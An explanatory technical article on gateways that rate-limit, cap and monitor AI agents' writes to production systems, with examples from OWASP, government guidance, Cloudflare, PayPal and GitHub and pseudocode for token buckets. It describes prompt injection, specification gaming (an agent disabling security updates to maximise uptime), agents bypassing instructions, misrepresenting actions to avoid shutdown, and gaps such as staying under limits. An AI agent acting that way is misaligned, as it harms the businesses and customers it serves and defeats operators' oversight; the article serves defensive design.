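# Rate limits, budget caps and anomaly alerts as gateway controls on AI agent writes to production systems

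## What a gateway is and which agent failures it is meant to contain

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling outside software in a loop. Companies connect agents to systems that hold live records or move money, such as help desks, customer databases and payment services. A gateway is a service between an agent and those systems. It checks each call against the operator's policy, then forwards or refuses it. The policy can limit how many operations pass in a given period, cap their total cost, and trigger an alert when activity looks unusual.

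Gateway controls are automated because human review can be too slow. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents can outpace the people monitoring them. For example, a person who reviews an agent's log at the end of the day may find mistaken refunds only after they have been paid.

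In this invented example, an online shop runs a support agent that updates customer tickets and issues refunds. The agent normally makes at most 120 ticket updates an hour and pays about 25 refunds a day, averaging $30 each, for a daily total of roughly $750.

### From model output to a changed record

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a program that runs the model and gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, known as a tool call, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or something else stops it.

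Developers once connected every tool to every agent by hand. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024, gives them a common standard. The owner of a system runs an MCP server. The agent's program gets a list of available tools from that server, then calls a tool by name in a fixed message format. Because the calls share a format, a single gateway can read those that many agents make to many systems.

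Some tool calls only fetch information, while a write changes something outside the agent, such as by updating a record, deploying code, sending a message or making a payment. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an online security community, illustrates the difference with an agent that recommends products. The agent needs permission to read the products table, but not to insert, update or delete rows. Reads can leak data or run up a bill, but they don't change the system. Velida relies on this in *Preventing Tool Misuse in AI Agents*. All 12 tools of his personal health assistant are reads, so an attacker who hijacked it could see his data but not delete it.

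A write also matters more in production, the live system that customers and staff depend on, than in a test system, a copy whose contents nobody needs. The agent may see the same tool in both and send calls with identical text, but the calls go to different addresses and use different credentials. A gateway therefore has to tell the two systems apart by the call's destination and cannot rely on the agent's description of where it is working.

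### One ticket update, there and back

Suppose a customer writes that a missing parcel has arrived. The support agent's model reads the message and produces a request to call the tool `update_ticket` for ticket 4817, with the status "resolved". The request has not changed anything yet. The agent's program sends it to the gateway with a credential that identifies the agent and a label for its current task.

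The gateway verifies the credential and checks that this agent may use `update_ticket`. It then looks up how many ticket updates this agent has made in the past hour, which is 83. That is below the operator's limit, so the gateway raises the count to 84 and forwards the call with a second credential, which the ticket system accepts and the agent never holds. The ticket system changes the record and reports success. The gateway logs the tool, the arguments, the time and the outcome, then returns the reply to the agent's program. The program adds the reply to the model's text, and the model moves on to the next ticket.

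If the count had already reached the limit, the gateway would have returned an error and sent nothing to the ticket system. The model would have received the error as more text. Whether it then waited, stopped or tried something else, the ticket would have stayed unchanged.

### How this differs from an ordinary API gateway

Gateways are much older than agents. Firms put them in front of their application programming interfaces (APIs), the addresses at which one program calls another, to check keys and count requests. These ordinary gateways can also limit an agent's tool calls. Velida's assistant, for example, sends every tool call through Microsoft's standard API gateway with a subscription key attached. The gateway can enforce a rate limit and a quota on that key however the agent behaves, and revoking the key cuts off all the tools at once.

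Velida lists as missing a per-conversation counter that would return an error after, say, 20 tool calls. An ordinary gateway has trouble with this because it receives a key and a stream of requests, with nothing to mark where each task begins and ends. A gateway built for agents attaches a task identifier to each call, so it can count calls per task. It also records identity in more detail. When several agents share one application key, the gateway cannot identify which of them went wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, and OWASP wants actions for a user to run with only that user's permissions.

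Call depth is the number of hand-offs between the original request and a given call. Some agents create sub-agents to do parts of a job. If the gateway gives each sub-agent its own limit, an agent that creates ten of them multiplies its limit by ten. A gateway for agents therefore has to trace each call back to the original task and count it against that task's limit. It also has to issue or verify the labels that link calls to tasks, since labels that an agent writes for itself may be wrong.

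A request count treats all requests as equal, but a call to a language model may cost a fraction of a cent or several dollars, depending on its length and the model. Cloudflare's *Spend limits*, the documentation for a commercial AI gateway, describes a gateway that calculates the dollar cost of each request from the model's prices and the amount of text, then blocks further requests once the running total reaches a budget. That gateway sits between an application and the companies that supply its models, so it would track what the support agent spends on model calls when deciding on a refund. The refund itself goes to the payment service and needs a gateway there.

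### Speed, total and time to notice

A rate limit restricts how fast an agent can make calls. A budget cap limits the cumulative cost of those calls, and the gateway refuses further calls once the cap is reached. An anomaly alert signals that activity departs from a learned or stated pattern. The alert doesn't stop the activity by itself, but it limits how long the activity goes unnoticed, provided someone is there to respond.

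Rate limits, budget caps and anomaly alerts cannot replace one another. According to *Usage Controls*, documentation from LlamaIndex, a company that sells document processing for AI applications, a rate limit allows unlimited total spending over time, while a usage cap allows any speed until the budget is used up.

Together, the three controls limit the total damage. Let r be the number of writes the gateway allows per hour, h the harm each write does, and T the hours until a person steps in. Ignoring short bursts, the damage is at most r × h × T or the cap, whichever is smaller. Suppose the shop allows ten refunds an hour and a fault makes the support agent send $30 refunds to people who are owed nothing. If staff step in after four hours, the shop has lost $1,200. A daily cap of $1,000 would have stopped the agent after 33 refunds, at $990. An alert that got someone to step in after half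 an hour would have limited the loss to $150.

The rate limit controls r but not h, so a $900 refund passes as easily as a $9 one. OWASP lists rate limits among measures that "will not prevent Excessive Agency, but can limit the level of damage caused". On that account, rate limits are meant to slow the harm enough for monitoring to catch it.

### Four ways to a harmful write

The simplest cause is a loop. The support agent sets a ticket to "waiting for customer", an old automatic rule in the ticket system sets it back to "open", and the agent finds an open ticket and starts again. At one update every two seconds, it would make 1,800 an hour, 15 times its normal maximum, and each call would be valid. In larger systems, several agents can get into a loop together. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a small coordination flaw leads several agents to replan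 and hand unclear subtasks to one another, making more tool calls each time, until the system runs short of resources.

An agent can misread an instruction even when its software has no fault. For example, a manager might tell it to "clear the old refund requests", meaning close them, and the agent pays them instead. An agent can also understand the instruction but reach the stated goal in a way nobody wanted, which researchers call specification gaming. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require restarts. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an assistant removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while making a booking.

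In prompt injection, an attacker writes a command into something the agent will read. This works because a model reads its instructions and its data as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. In OWASP's example, an assistant that summarises a user's mail opens a message telling it to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Support agents are unusually exposed because their job is to read text from strangers. Velida's simplest case of tool misuse is a customer service bot talked into issuing refunds.

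An attacker who steals an agent's credentials may act without involving the agent. The agencies warn that thieves can take the secret keys agents use to prove their identity when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them among agents or store them badly. The thief's calls then carry a trusted name, so the audit log looks legitimate. One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the invented shop. In it, an attacker compromises a scheduling add-on in an agent that sorts support tickets, uses the agent's standing permissions to reach account functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

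### Counting without asking why

When the fortieth refund request of the day arrives under an agent's identity, the gateway records that identity, the tool `issue_refund`, an amount, a time and a count. The record is the same whether the agent is stuck in a loop, has misunderstood its manager, is following instructions in a stranger's ticket, or is idle while a thief uses its key. A daily limit of 39 refunds therefore blocks the request in all four cases, without the gateway having to identify the cause. OWASP similarly defines Excessive Agency as a vulnerability to damaging actions, whatever has caused the model to malfunction. It tells developers to put authorisation in the systems that receive the calls rather than leave the model to judge what it may do.

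A gateway can enforce a limit of 39 refunds a day more reliably than the agent's instructions can, although writing the limit into the instructions is easier. An attacker can add to the text that contains those instructions, and the model would have to keep count. The agencies also note that agents may bypass system-level instructions to reach a goal, and that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions to avoid shutdown. The gateway's counter does not depend on the agent's instructions, so text added to them cannot raise the limit. However, the counter restricts a thief only while his calls go through the gateway, so someone who has stolen the payment service's own key and can reach that service directly can bypass it.

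The drawback is that the gateway limits writes without regard to their purpose. If a courier loses a van and 200 customers are owed refunds, the gateway refuses the fortieth refund just as it would if that refund were fraudulent. It also lets through a fraudulent $30 refund that is only the twelfth of the day. The mechanism is the same for all four causes, but it will not work equally well against each. A loop hits the limit quickly, while a patient thief can find out where the limit is and stay below it. The agencies also observe that detection tuned to normal behaviour may miss an impostor until a confirmed anomaly surfaces.

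Other monitors can supply some of the information a gateway misses. The agencies want operators to monitor an agent's internal reasoning along with its inputs and outputs, and to flag when its behaviour diverges from its stated intentions. A gateway that handles only tool calls has access to the agent's behaviour but not its stated intentions, which have to come from inside the agent's own program.

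### What official guidance asks for

On 1 May 2026, CISA, the American civilian cyber agency, and its partners released joint guidance that is the nearest thing to a government position on these controls (CISA, 2026). It recommends that operators limit agents' use of resources, with rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious workflows. It also recommends run-time anomaly detection, based on rules or a baseline of past behaviour, that can trigger "alerts or pauses". It calls for constraints that agents cannot override and a central point that checks identity and authorisation for every request, which amounts to a gateway, though the guidance does not use that term. It gives no figures for the limits and does not call for a spending cap.

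The cap comes from OWASP, which keeps separate lists for agents and for language models. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) launched the agent list in December 2025. Its entries overlap considerably with the four causes. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* attributes "agent goal hijack" to injected instructions, includes ambiguous instructions under "tool misuse and exploitation" and the exploitation of inherited credentials under "identity and privilege abuse", and describes "cascading failures" as one fault spreading through many agents and tools. The entry on tool misuse, as Velida quotes it, contains all three controls. It calls for a maximum rate for each tool, "usage ceilings (cost, rate, or token budgets)" that throttle the agent or revoke its access when it exceeds them, and continuous monitoring for anomalous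 execution rates and odd sequences of tools, such as a database read followed by an external transfer.

The language-model list has moved in the same direction. In the edition that OWASP (2026) published on 3 August 2026, Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third, and Unbounded Consumption, which covers runaway use of computing resources, rose from tenth to sixth. According to the security firm Citadelo, incident data now accounts for a quarter of the weighting and community votes for the rest, so the ranking still mostly reflects what practitioners worry about. The incident data came from 7,714 cases in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had taken over a donated Agent Control Standard, which is intended to help enforce its advice while agents run.

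Some of the agencies' advice is stricter than any limit a gateway could enforce by counting. They say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and that a person should approve any high-impact action before it happens. The support agent's ticket updates fit this advice. Its refunds are harder to classify, because each is small but together they come to $750 a day. The agencies leave the system's designers or operators to decide which actions need approval, and say they must not delegate that decision to the agent.

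## Routing every write through the gateway and classifying it

A gateway can limit only the writes that pass through it. An operator therefore has to make it the only route for writes, then decide how to classify and count them. The operator should find out what depends on a key or address before withdrawing or blocking it, because cutting it off too early can stop normal business.

### List every path by which the agent can write

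The agent's configuration lists only some of the paths by which it can write to production systems. The support agent's configuration lists two write tools, `update_ticket` and `issue_refund`. If its program can also run shell commands, it can send a request to the payment service from the command line. A browser logged in to the help desk lets it use every control a human clerk has. Some paths are indirect. Updating a ticket might move money, for example, if an old rule in the ticket system pays a refund whenever a ticket's status changes to "lost in post". For each path, the operator should record the target system, the credential, the network address and the largest change one call can make.

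Employees can also open new paths without telling anyone, since connecting an agent to another MCP server takes one line of configuration. Liu (2026), in *Three Key Operational Patterns You Need to Prevent MCP Horror Stories*, describes an engineer who found a server through a web search and installed it without review. Three weeks later the security team discovered that code and keys had leaked, and no log recorded what had happened.

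Network logs can reveal some of these connections. Gerstenhaber and Johnson, in *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it*, distinguish "shadow MCP", a connection to a server the company never approved, from portal bypass, in which an employee skips the gateway by connecting directly to an approved server's address. Cloudflare's first detection method searched for addresses containing "mcp", which missed servers with ordinary names. A header that states the protocol version is a better sign, and the July 2026 edition of MCP requires it on every POST request, the kind that carries a tool call. A request without the header may still be MCP traffic, because older clients may leave it out. A server running on the same machine as the agent sends no network traffic, so the operator has to inspect the machine too.

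### Move the credentials into the gateway

Once the list exists, the operator takes the agent's keys away. The gateway keeps the payment service's key, and the agent gets a credential that only the gateway accepts. A ZenML tutorial describes an agent that requests a page from an internal wiki but has no wiki token. Its network settings send the request to a proxy, which recognises the wiki's address, attaches the token and forwards the request, and the agent receives the page.

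A key stored elsewhere on the agent's machine can still leak. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), a prompt-injected agent that can run shell commands may find secrets in configuration files, logs and the records of running processes, then publish them in a comment. GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents on code repositories, therefore give the agent no secrets. A gateway in a separate container holds the credentials for MCP servers, and another proxy holds those for the language model. Keeping secrets from coding agents is harder because they need compilers and other files from the host machine. GitHub lets the agent read the host's files but covers selected folders with empty ones.

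Other designs place the boundary differently. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a service that keeps both the agent's loop and credentials outside the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent's code runs. hi120ki explains in *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* that a proxy fetches tokens from a vault when the agent calls an MCP tool. For code repositories, the service instead embeds an access token in the repository's connection settings, so the agent can push code with the ordinary `git` command, a write path that an inventory of MCP tools would miss.

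After the move, the operator should replace every key the agent had, since copies may survive in old logs or conversations. The operator can check the setup by sending each type of write straight to its target from the agent's machine, using whatever credentials are there, and every attempt should fail.

### Close the direct network routes

Some internal services accept any request from inside the company network, even without a key. An agent may also find a key that nobody knew about. Network rules cover both cases if they allow the agent's machine to connect only to the gateway and the target system to accept writes only from the gateway.

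Cloudflare's version of the first rule blocks any detected MCP traffic that did not come through its MCP gateway, which it calls a portal. Gerstenhaber and Johnson add that approved servers must also reject direct requests, for instance by accepting connections only from certain addresses. Requests from a laptop on a home network may bypass the filter, but an approved server will still reject them. The filter is still needed to block traffic to unapproved servers.

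A partial block can easily be mistaken for a complete one. According to GitHub's documentation, the firewall around its Copilot agent applies only to processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not to MCP servers or the setup steps that run beforehand. An operator who tested it by typing a forbidden address into the agent's shell would see the request fail, while an MCP server on the same machine could still reach that address. The operator has to run the test from every kind of process on the list.

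### Keep policy and counters where the agent cannot write

A limit does not reliably constrain an agent that can edit it. An agent may get this access by accident, for example when a coding agent works in the repository that holds the gateway's settings, or when a database tool can reach the table that stores the counts. API7's *Rate Limits and Budgets* documents a gateway in which an administrator changes a rate limit with a single web request and an admin token. An agent that found the token and could reach the address for that request could raise its own limit. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) argues more generally, how far an agent's damage can spread depends on what the agent is able to do, and a warning in its prompt does not reduce that.

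Gerstenhaber and Johnson compare three places to run the check. A check inside the agent's program can inspect the tool and its arguments early and covers servers on the same machine, but the company has to rebuild it for every program its staff use. A network filter covers more remote connections than the other two but misses local ones. A check at the server has access to the caller's identity, the tool and the validated arguments, and is the last chance to refuse a call before the tool runs, but it protects only the servers that have it. Counters that enforce limits belong at the server or in a gateway directly in front of it. A check inside the agent's program is still useful for local tools, but users can often switch it off.

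GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* separates the agent from its writes more strictly. It defines the agent as an untrusted process with read-only permissions. While the agent runs, it can only propose writes, which a separate server stores. After the agent exits, fixed programs filter the proposals, moderate the text and remove secrets, and a separate job with its own permissions applies what remains. A workflow's author can allow, say, three proposed code changes per run. Because the whole batch is complete before anything changes, the gateway can check its total size. However, the agent cannot act on the result of a write. This would suit a nightly clean-up of old tickets, but not a support agent that has to tell a waiting customer whether a refund went through.

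### Give each agent session its own identity

In *WriteGuard*, Roe-Meschke and Johnson imagine an engineer named Joe whose account closes thousands of tickets in an afternoon. He has three sessions running at once, each a single run of an agent, and finding the faulty one takes half an hour. Repairing the tickets is harder because Joe was also closing some by hand and every change carries his name. If each session had its own identity, staff could stop only the faulty one and list exactly what it had changed.

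MCP does not supply that identity. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July edition removed sessions and the header that identified them. Agents' programs "should" name themselves on each request, but nothing verifies the name. A server can link several calls by returning an identifier, such as a shopping basket's number, which the model repeats in later calls. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that such identifiers are untrusted input, and that one user's basket number should never open another user's basket. For the same reason, a gateway should not count writes by an identifier that the model carries.

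The gateway or a service beside it has to issue the identity instead. When a session starts, the agent's program authenticates and receives a signed token containing the identities of the agent, the person it works for and the session, plus an expiry time. The program attaches the token to each call, outside the text that the model reads and writes. The gateway checks the signature and adds the call to that session's count.

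The payments company PayPal issues tokens of this kind for platforms that call language models on behalf of staff. In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) explain that the token names the user and the platform and can carry labels for the workflow and run. The platform cannot choose the user, since the name comes from the company's sign-in system. The labels help with record-keeping but never grant permissions. The gateway verifies signatures locally, without contacting the issuing service on every request.

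An agent can evade a per-session limit by opening more sessions. If the shop allows three refunds per session and the support agent handles 40 sessions in a day, it can issue 120 refunds that day. The operator also needs a limit on the agent's total across all sessions, and each call has to pass both limits.

### WriteGuard's risk tiers and labels

Cloudflare built WriteGuard, a layer that checks calls to its MCP servers, before it let its employees' agents write to internal systems. InfoQ's *Cloudflare WriteGuard Brings Fine-Grained Security Controls for MCP Servers* (2026) reported in August that the company was offering it to customers in a private beta. Roe-Meschke and Johnson describe four risk tiers:

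| Tier | Cloudflare's examples |
|---|---|
| Read only | Search issues, read a proposed code change, view the status of a build |
| Minimal impact | Leave a reaction, follow an issue, clear a notification |
| Contained write | Comment on a code change, propose a new one, edit one field of an issue |
| Critical | Merge a code change, start a production deployment, delete records in bulk |

Each tool also has a switch that enables or disables it. At Cloudflare, merging code usually starts a deployment, so the company puts the merge tool in the critical tier and disables it for agents. If an agent calls it anyway, WriteGuard records the attempt and refuses the call before the tool's code runs. In the customer version, according to Cloudflare's *Give agents write access. Keep control*, write tools stay off until an administrator allows them, including any that a supplier adds later.

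When WriteGuard allows a contained write, it adds a visible label in a format the application can display. For example, a comment on a code change includes a note that an agent wrote it. WriteGuard also sends an audit event to a central log, with the server, tool, tier, outcome (success, failure or blocked), user, client program and duration. It leaves out values it classifies as secret.

Cloudflare chose to give Joe's agent Joe's permissions rather than a separate account, so it cannot close an issue that he could not close himself. Separate accounts would have added a second set of permissions to maintain and weakened the link to the person responsible. The drawback is that applications see only Joe's credentials, so WriteGuard adds the client and session to his identity. Sharing permissions suits an employee's assistant better than the shop's support agent, which works through the night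 without acting for any particular employee. That agent needs its own account and a named person who answers for it.

The description of WriteGuard mentions no rate limits. Closing a ticket resembles updating a field of an issue, which is a contained write. WriteGuard as described would label and log each of Joe's thousands of closures, which would help staff find the session, but it would not stop the session for making too many. API7's gateway does limit the number of calls. In an example from its documentation, one key may make 100 calls a minute to a code-hosting server and 10 a minute to a payment server, and the gateway refuses any further call before contacting the server.

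The audit log should not also serve as the counter. WriteGuard sends its audit events asynchronously, so the agent gets its reply without waiting for the event to reach the log. PayPal once handled its usage records similarly, through an in-memory queue. Sasidharan and colleagues found that the queue silently lost records when it filled up, a server shut down or a caller disconnected early. PayPal moved the records to its proxy's access log, which has a small and known window for loss. A counter fed by such a queue would undercount during a burst of calls, when the limit matters most.

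### PayPal's gateway and the delay it adds

PayPal's Cosmos LLM Gateway shows that one checkpoint can handle heavy traffic. In September 2026 it served more than 12,000 developers and handled millions of requests a day for more than 100 models. The gateway authenticates callers by their internal credential, checks whether they may use the requested model, obtains the supplier's credential, applies its rate and spending rules, and forwards the request. It never passes the supplier's credential to the caller.

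A compulsory gateway should add little delay to the support agent's writes, although slowness is a common objection to such gateways. In a benchmark, PayPal's gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds per request, and no more than 11 milliseconds to 99 per cent of requests. It handled about 2,250 requests per second on two small servers, and doubling the request rate did not change the delays. The conditions were favourable because all simulated users shared one credential, which let the gateway authenticate them from memory, and the measurement excluded any work on the reply. Even so, the support agent makes at most 120 ticket updates an hour, so an extra 11 milliseconds on each would add about 1.3 seconds an hour.

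The benchmark covers calls to language models, not writes. The Cosmos gateway controls which models a program may use, and its companion system, the MCP Hub, controls which tools the program may reach. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes PayPal's tool gateway, called AI Proxy. AI Proxy covers more than 100 internal MCP servers with over 2,000 tools, limits each user to certain servers and logs activity for audit. The shop also needs one gateway for models and one for tools. If both receive the same session token, staff can match each refund to the model output that led to it.

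Centralisation also makes the gateway a new target for attackers. Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway handles credentials for every model supplier, so its security has to match the most sensitive work it serves. The shop's agent can no longer leak the payment key, but anyone who breaks into the gateway gets that key and all the others.

### Decide what counts as one write

The simplest unit to count is the tool call. API7's gateway counts each one as a single request, whatever it changes. This works for `update_ticket`, which accepts one ticket number and changes one record, but not for tools whose arguments determine the size of the change.

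In SQL, the standard language for databases, the command `UPDATE tickets SET status = 'resolved' WHERE id = 4817` closes one ticket. Without the `WHERE` condition, it closes every ticket in the table. Either command is a single call to the same tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the standard's specification, includes a sample tool called `execute_sql`, whose requests carry the tool's name and the database region in the headers and the query in the body. Headers let a gateway route calls quickly, which Model Context Protocol (2026) promotes as a benefit of the new edition, but a gateway that reads only headers cannot tell the two commands apart.

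A single request to a bulk endpoint can contain a long list of writes. According to StackOne's documentation, PayPal's batch payout tool can pay up to 15,000 recipients in one call. GraphQL, a query language for web services, lets a caller put many labeled operations in one request. An agent could send 2,000 operations this way (`a1: closeTicket(id: 1)`, `a2: closeTicket(id: 2)` and so on), and a gateway that counts web requests would record one.

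The table compares units for several invented requests, assuming a shop with 40,000 tickets, each from a different customer.

| Request | Calls | Records changed | People affected | Money paid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Update ticket 4817 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $0 |
| SQL update with no condition | 1 | 40,000 | 40,000 | $0 |
| GraphQL request with 2,000 closures | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | $0 |
| Message to a mailing list of 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 5,000 | $0 |
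| Refund of $900 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $900 |
| Batch payout of $30 each to 15,000 people | 1 | 15,000 | 15,000 | $450,000 |

No single column ranks these requests sensibly. The $900 refund looks as small as a ticket update in every column but the last, and the mailing-list message stands out only in the number of people it reaches. The earlier bound on damage, r × h × T, was based on each permitted call doing a known amount of harm h. If one call can make n changes, each doing harm h, the bound becomes r × n × h × T. A limit of ten batch payouts an hour, at $30 per recipient, would allow $4.5 million in the first hour.

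The operator should count calls to every tool, since this catches loops, and also count the units that measure the harm each tool can do: records for databases, recipients for messages and dollars for payments. A call must pass every limit that applies to it. The gateway needs these counts before the write happens. For a bulk endpoint, it can count the entries in the list. For GraphQL, it has to parse the request and count the operations, or accept only requests that the operator approved in advance.

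SQL is harder, because the text of a command does not show how many rows it will match. The server can run the command inside a transaction, a group of changes the database can still undo, then read the number of affected rows and cancel if it is too high. That number may omit changes the database makes automatically in other tables. Mailing lists pose a similar problem, since the call contains one address and only the mail system has the list of recipients.

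Replacing a broad tool with a narrow one is often easier. If `update_ticket` covers the support agent's work, the agent doesn't need to write SQL, and each call can change at most one ticket. If a broad tool is unavoidable and the gateway cannot determine how much a call will change, the tool belongs in the critical tier.

### Treat a tool's read-only label as a hint

Sorting 2,000 tools by hand is slow, and MCP seems to offer a shortcut. A server can label each tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with outside systems. If a server gives no labels, the standard's default is to treat the tool as one that may destroy data. An operator could have the gateway read these labels and apply write limits only to tools not labeled read-only.

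Whoever runs the server writes the labels, so they can be false. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns on its official blog that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. Under the specification, agents' programs are to distrust labels unless they trust the server. An honest developer can also mislabel a tool, for instance by marking a database tool read-only because people use it for searches, although it accepts any SQL command. The operator can reasonably use labels from the company's own servers to draft the tiers, which a person then checks. For servers run by others, the operator should start with every tool classed as a write and switched off.

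The gateway also has to attach each classification to the right tool. Tool names need to be unique only within one server, so two servers may each have a tool called `search`, one of which also saves the query to a customer's record. The gateway should combine the tool's name with a server name the operator assigns, because the names servers report for themselves can clash too. Operators also need to spell the server name correctly when they set a limit. API7's gateway accepts a limit for a server it does not recognise, in case someone adds that server later, so a limit set for "payment" does nothing if the server is registered as "payments".

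For tools that should only read, the operator can enforce the label by giving the gateway a read-only database login. If a tool labeled read-only tries to write, the database rejects the write.

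## Limiting how fast an agent can write

Once the gateway can identify and count writes, it can limit how fast they happen. Engineers used such limits to contain human mistakes long before AI agents existed. On 28 February 2017, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) employee was investigating a slow billing system for S3, a storage service that many websites depend on. The employee ran a standard command to remove a few servers but mistyped an input and removed far more. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the lost servers supported the index of every object stored in the region, and S3 took more than four hours to return to normal.

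The employee was authorised and the command was valid, so a permission check would have let it through. AWS changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any removal that would take a system below its minimum capacity. The slower pace gives staff time to notice a mistake, and the minimum protects the system even if they don't.

### Fixed and sliding windows

The simplest rate limit is a fixed window, in which the gateway counts each agent's writes and resets the count at the end of each clock period, such as an hour. Suppose the shop allows its support agent 200 ticket updates an hour, well above the agent's normal maximum of 120.

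A limit of 200 updates an hour that resets on the hour can let through 400 in under 15 minutes. If the agent gets stuck in a loop at 10:53:20 and updates a ticket every two seconds, it makes 200 updates by 11:00 and another 200 by 11:06:40. An agent that sends its calls in parallel could make all 400 within seconds of 11:00. API7's *API Key and Model Rate Limits* describes the same weakness in the company's AISIX gateway, where windows follow the clock by default. With a limit of 100 requests a minute, AISIX admits 100 at 10:00:50 and another 100 at 10:01:05.

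A sliding window has no reset, because the gateway stores the time of each write and, when a new one arrives, counts those from the past 60 minutes. To save memory, AISIX instead groups requests into short steps, five minutes long for an hourly limit, and adds up the steps that cover the window. No hour can exceed the limit, but a request may be counted for up to one step too long.

A sliding window still allows all 200 updates at once. The looping agent would use up its allowance in under seven minutes, and the gateway would then block its updates for most of an hour, even if staff fixed the fault in the meantime.

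### The token bucket

A token bucket limits burst size and long-run rate separately. The gateway gives each agent a store of permits, traditionally called tokens but unrelated to the text tokens a model reads. The store holds at most b permits and refills at a rate of r. Each write uses one permit, and the gateway refuses a write if no whole permit is left.

```
function allow(key, n):        # n = permits needed, usually 1
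    now = time()
    bucket = load(key)         # a new bucket starts with b permits
    refill = r * (now - bucket.updated)
    bucket.permits = min(b, bucket.permits + refill)
    bucket.updated = now
    if bucket.permits >= n:
        bucket.permits = bucket.permits - n
        save(key, bucket)
        return ALLOW
    save(key, bucket)
    return REFUSE, retry_after = (n - bucket.permits) / r
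```

The code calculates the refill when a write arrives, so it needs no background timer. A call that changes several records can use several permits. If it needs more than b permits, waiting will never help, so the gateway should reject it immediately.

The most writes the bucket can allow follows from counting permits. At the start of any period of length T, the bucket holds at most b permits. At most rT more arrive during the period. Since each write uses one permit and the bucket cannot go below zero, the number of writes W satisfies:

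W ≤ b + rT

For the support agent, let r be 3 permits a minute and b be 20, which leaves some room above its normal maximum of two updates a minute. The agent can make at most 20 + 3 × 10 = 50 updates in any ten minutes, and 20 + 3 × 60 = 200 in any hour. The earlier estimate of damage, r × h × T, ignored bursts. With bursts included, the damage is at most h × (b + rT), where h is the harm from one write.

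If the agent starts looping with a full bucket, 22 updates go through in the first 42 seconds, then only one every 20 seconds. If someone steps in after ten minutes, the bucket has allowed at most 50 updates, while the sliding window would have allowed 200. However, the bucket doesn't stop the loop, and an agent left alone would continue to make 180 updates an hour.

### The leaky bucket and its timestamp form

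In a leaky bucket, each write adds a unit of water, and the water drains at rate r. The gateway refuses a write that would make the bucket overflow. The water level equals the number of permits missing from a token bucket with the same capacity b and rate r, so the two algorithms accept exactly the same writes.

Engineers also use the name "leaky bucket" for a queue that holds requests and releases them at a steady rate. With r at 3 a minute, the last of 20 simultaneous ticket updates would wait 380 seconds. By then the customer may have replied, making the update wrong. The agent's program may also have timed out and resent the update, leaving two copies in the queue. Refusing a write is usually safer than delaying it, because the agent can check the ticket again before retrying.

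The generic cell rate algorithm was developed for telecommunications networks that carried data in small, equal cells. It gives the same result as a token bucket but stores only one time for each agent. This time, here called `due`, is when the next write would be due if the agent spaced its writes evenly. A write may arrive before `due` by at most `slack`, a fixed length of time.

```
gap = 1 / r                 # 20 seconds
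slack = (b - 1) * gap       # 380 seconds

if now < due - slack:
    return REFUSE, retry_after = due - slack - now
due = max(now, due) + gap
return ALLOW
```

If the support agent has been idle and sends 20 updates at noon, each update moves `due` forward by 20 seconds, leaving it at 12:06:40. If a twenty-first update arrives one second later, the gateway subtracts the slack from `due` and gets 12:00:20, so it refuses the update and returns a wait of 19 seconds.

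The table compares the algorithms for one agent.

| Algorithm | Setting | Most writes in any ten minutes | Most writes in any hour | Stored for each agent |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Fixed window | 200 an hour | 400 | 400 | One count and the window's start |
| Exact sliding window | 200 an hour | 200 | 200 | Up to 200 times |
| Token bucket | b = 20, r = 3 a minute | 50 | 200 | Permits left and one time |
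| Generic cell rate algorithm | Gap 20 s, slack 380 s | 50 | 200 | One time |
| Leaky bucket as a queue | One every 20 s | 31 | 181 | All waiting writes |

### Choosing the key and nesting the limits

Each limit also needs a key, the value that determines which writes share a bucket. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents, recommends separate limits for each agent, tool and session. The key can also be the user or the record that the write changes, but every choice of key lets some excess writes through.

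| Key | What the limit contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A fault in one agent | The same fault in many copies |
| Session | One task that goes wrong | Harm spread over many short sessions |
| User | One person's activity through several agents | Agents that act for no particular user |
| Tool | Overuse of one dangerous tool | Harm spread across several tools |
| Target resource | Repeated changes to one record | One change to each of thousands of records |

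Limiting writes to each resource can catch some loops early. The looping support agent keeps changing the same ticket, so a limit of five updates per ticket per hour would stop it within ten seconds. The same limit would not stop an agent that wrongly closes thousands of tickets once each.

Limits on individual agents add up, just as limits on sessions do. If the shop divides the same work among forty copies of its support agent and gives each copy its own bucket of 200 updates an hour, together they can make 8,000 an hour, even though the shop still needs only 120. The shop therefore needs a bucket of 200 an hour shared by all forty, with a smaller one for each copy so that a single faulty copy cannot use up the shared allowance.

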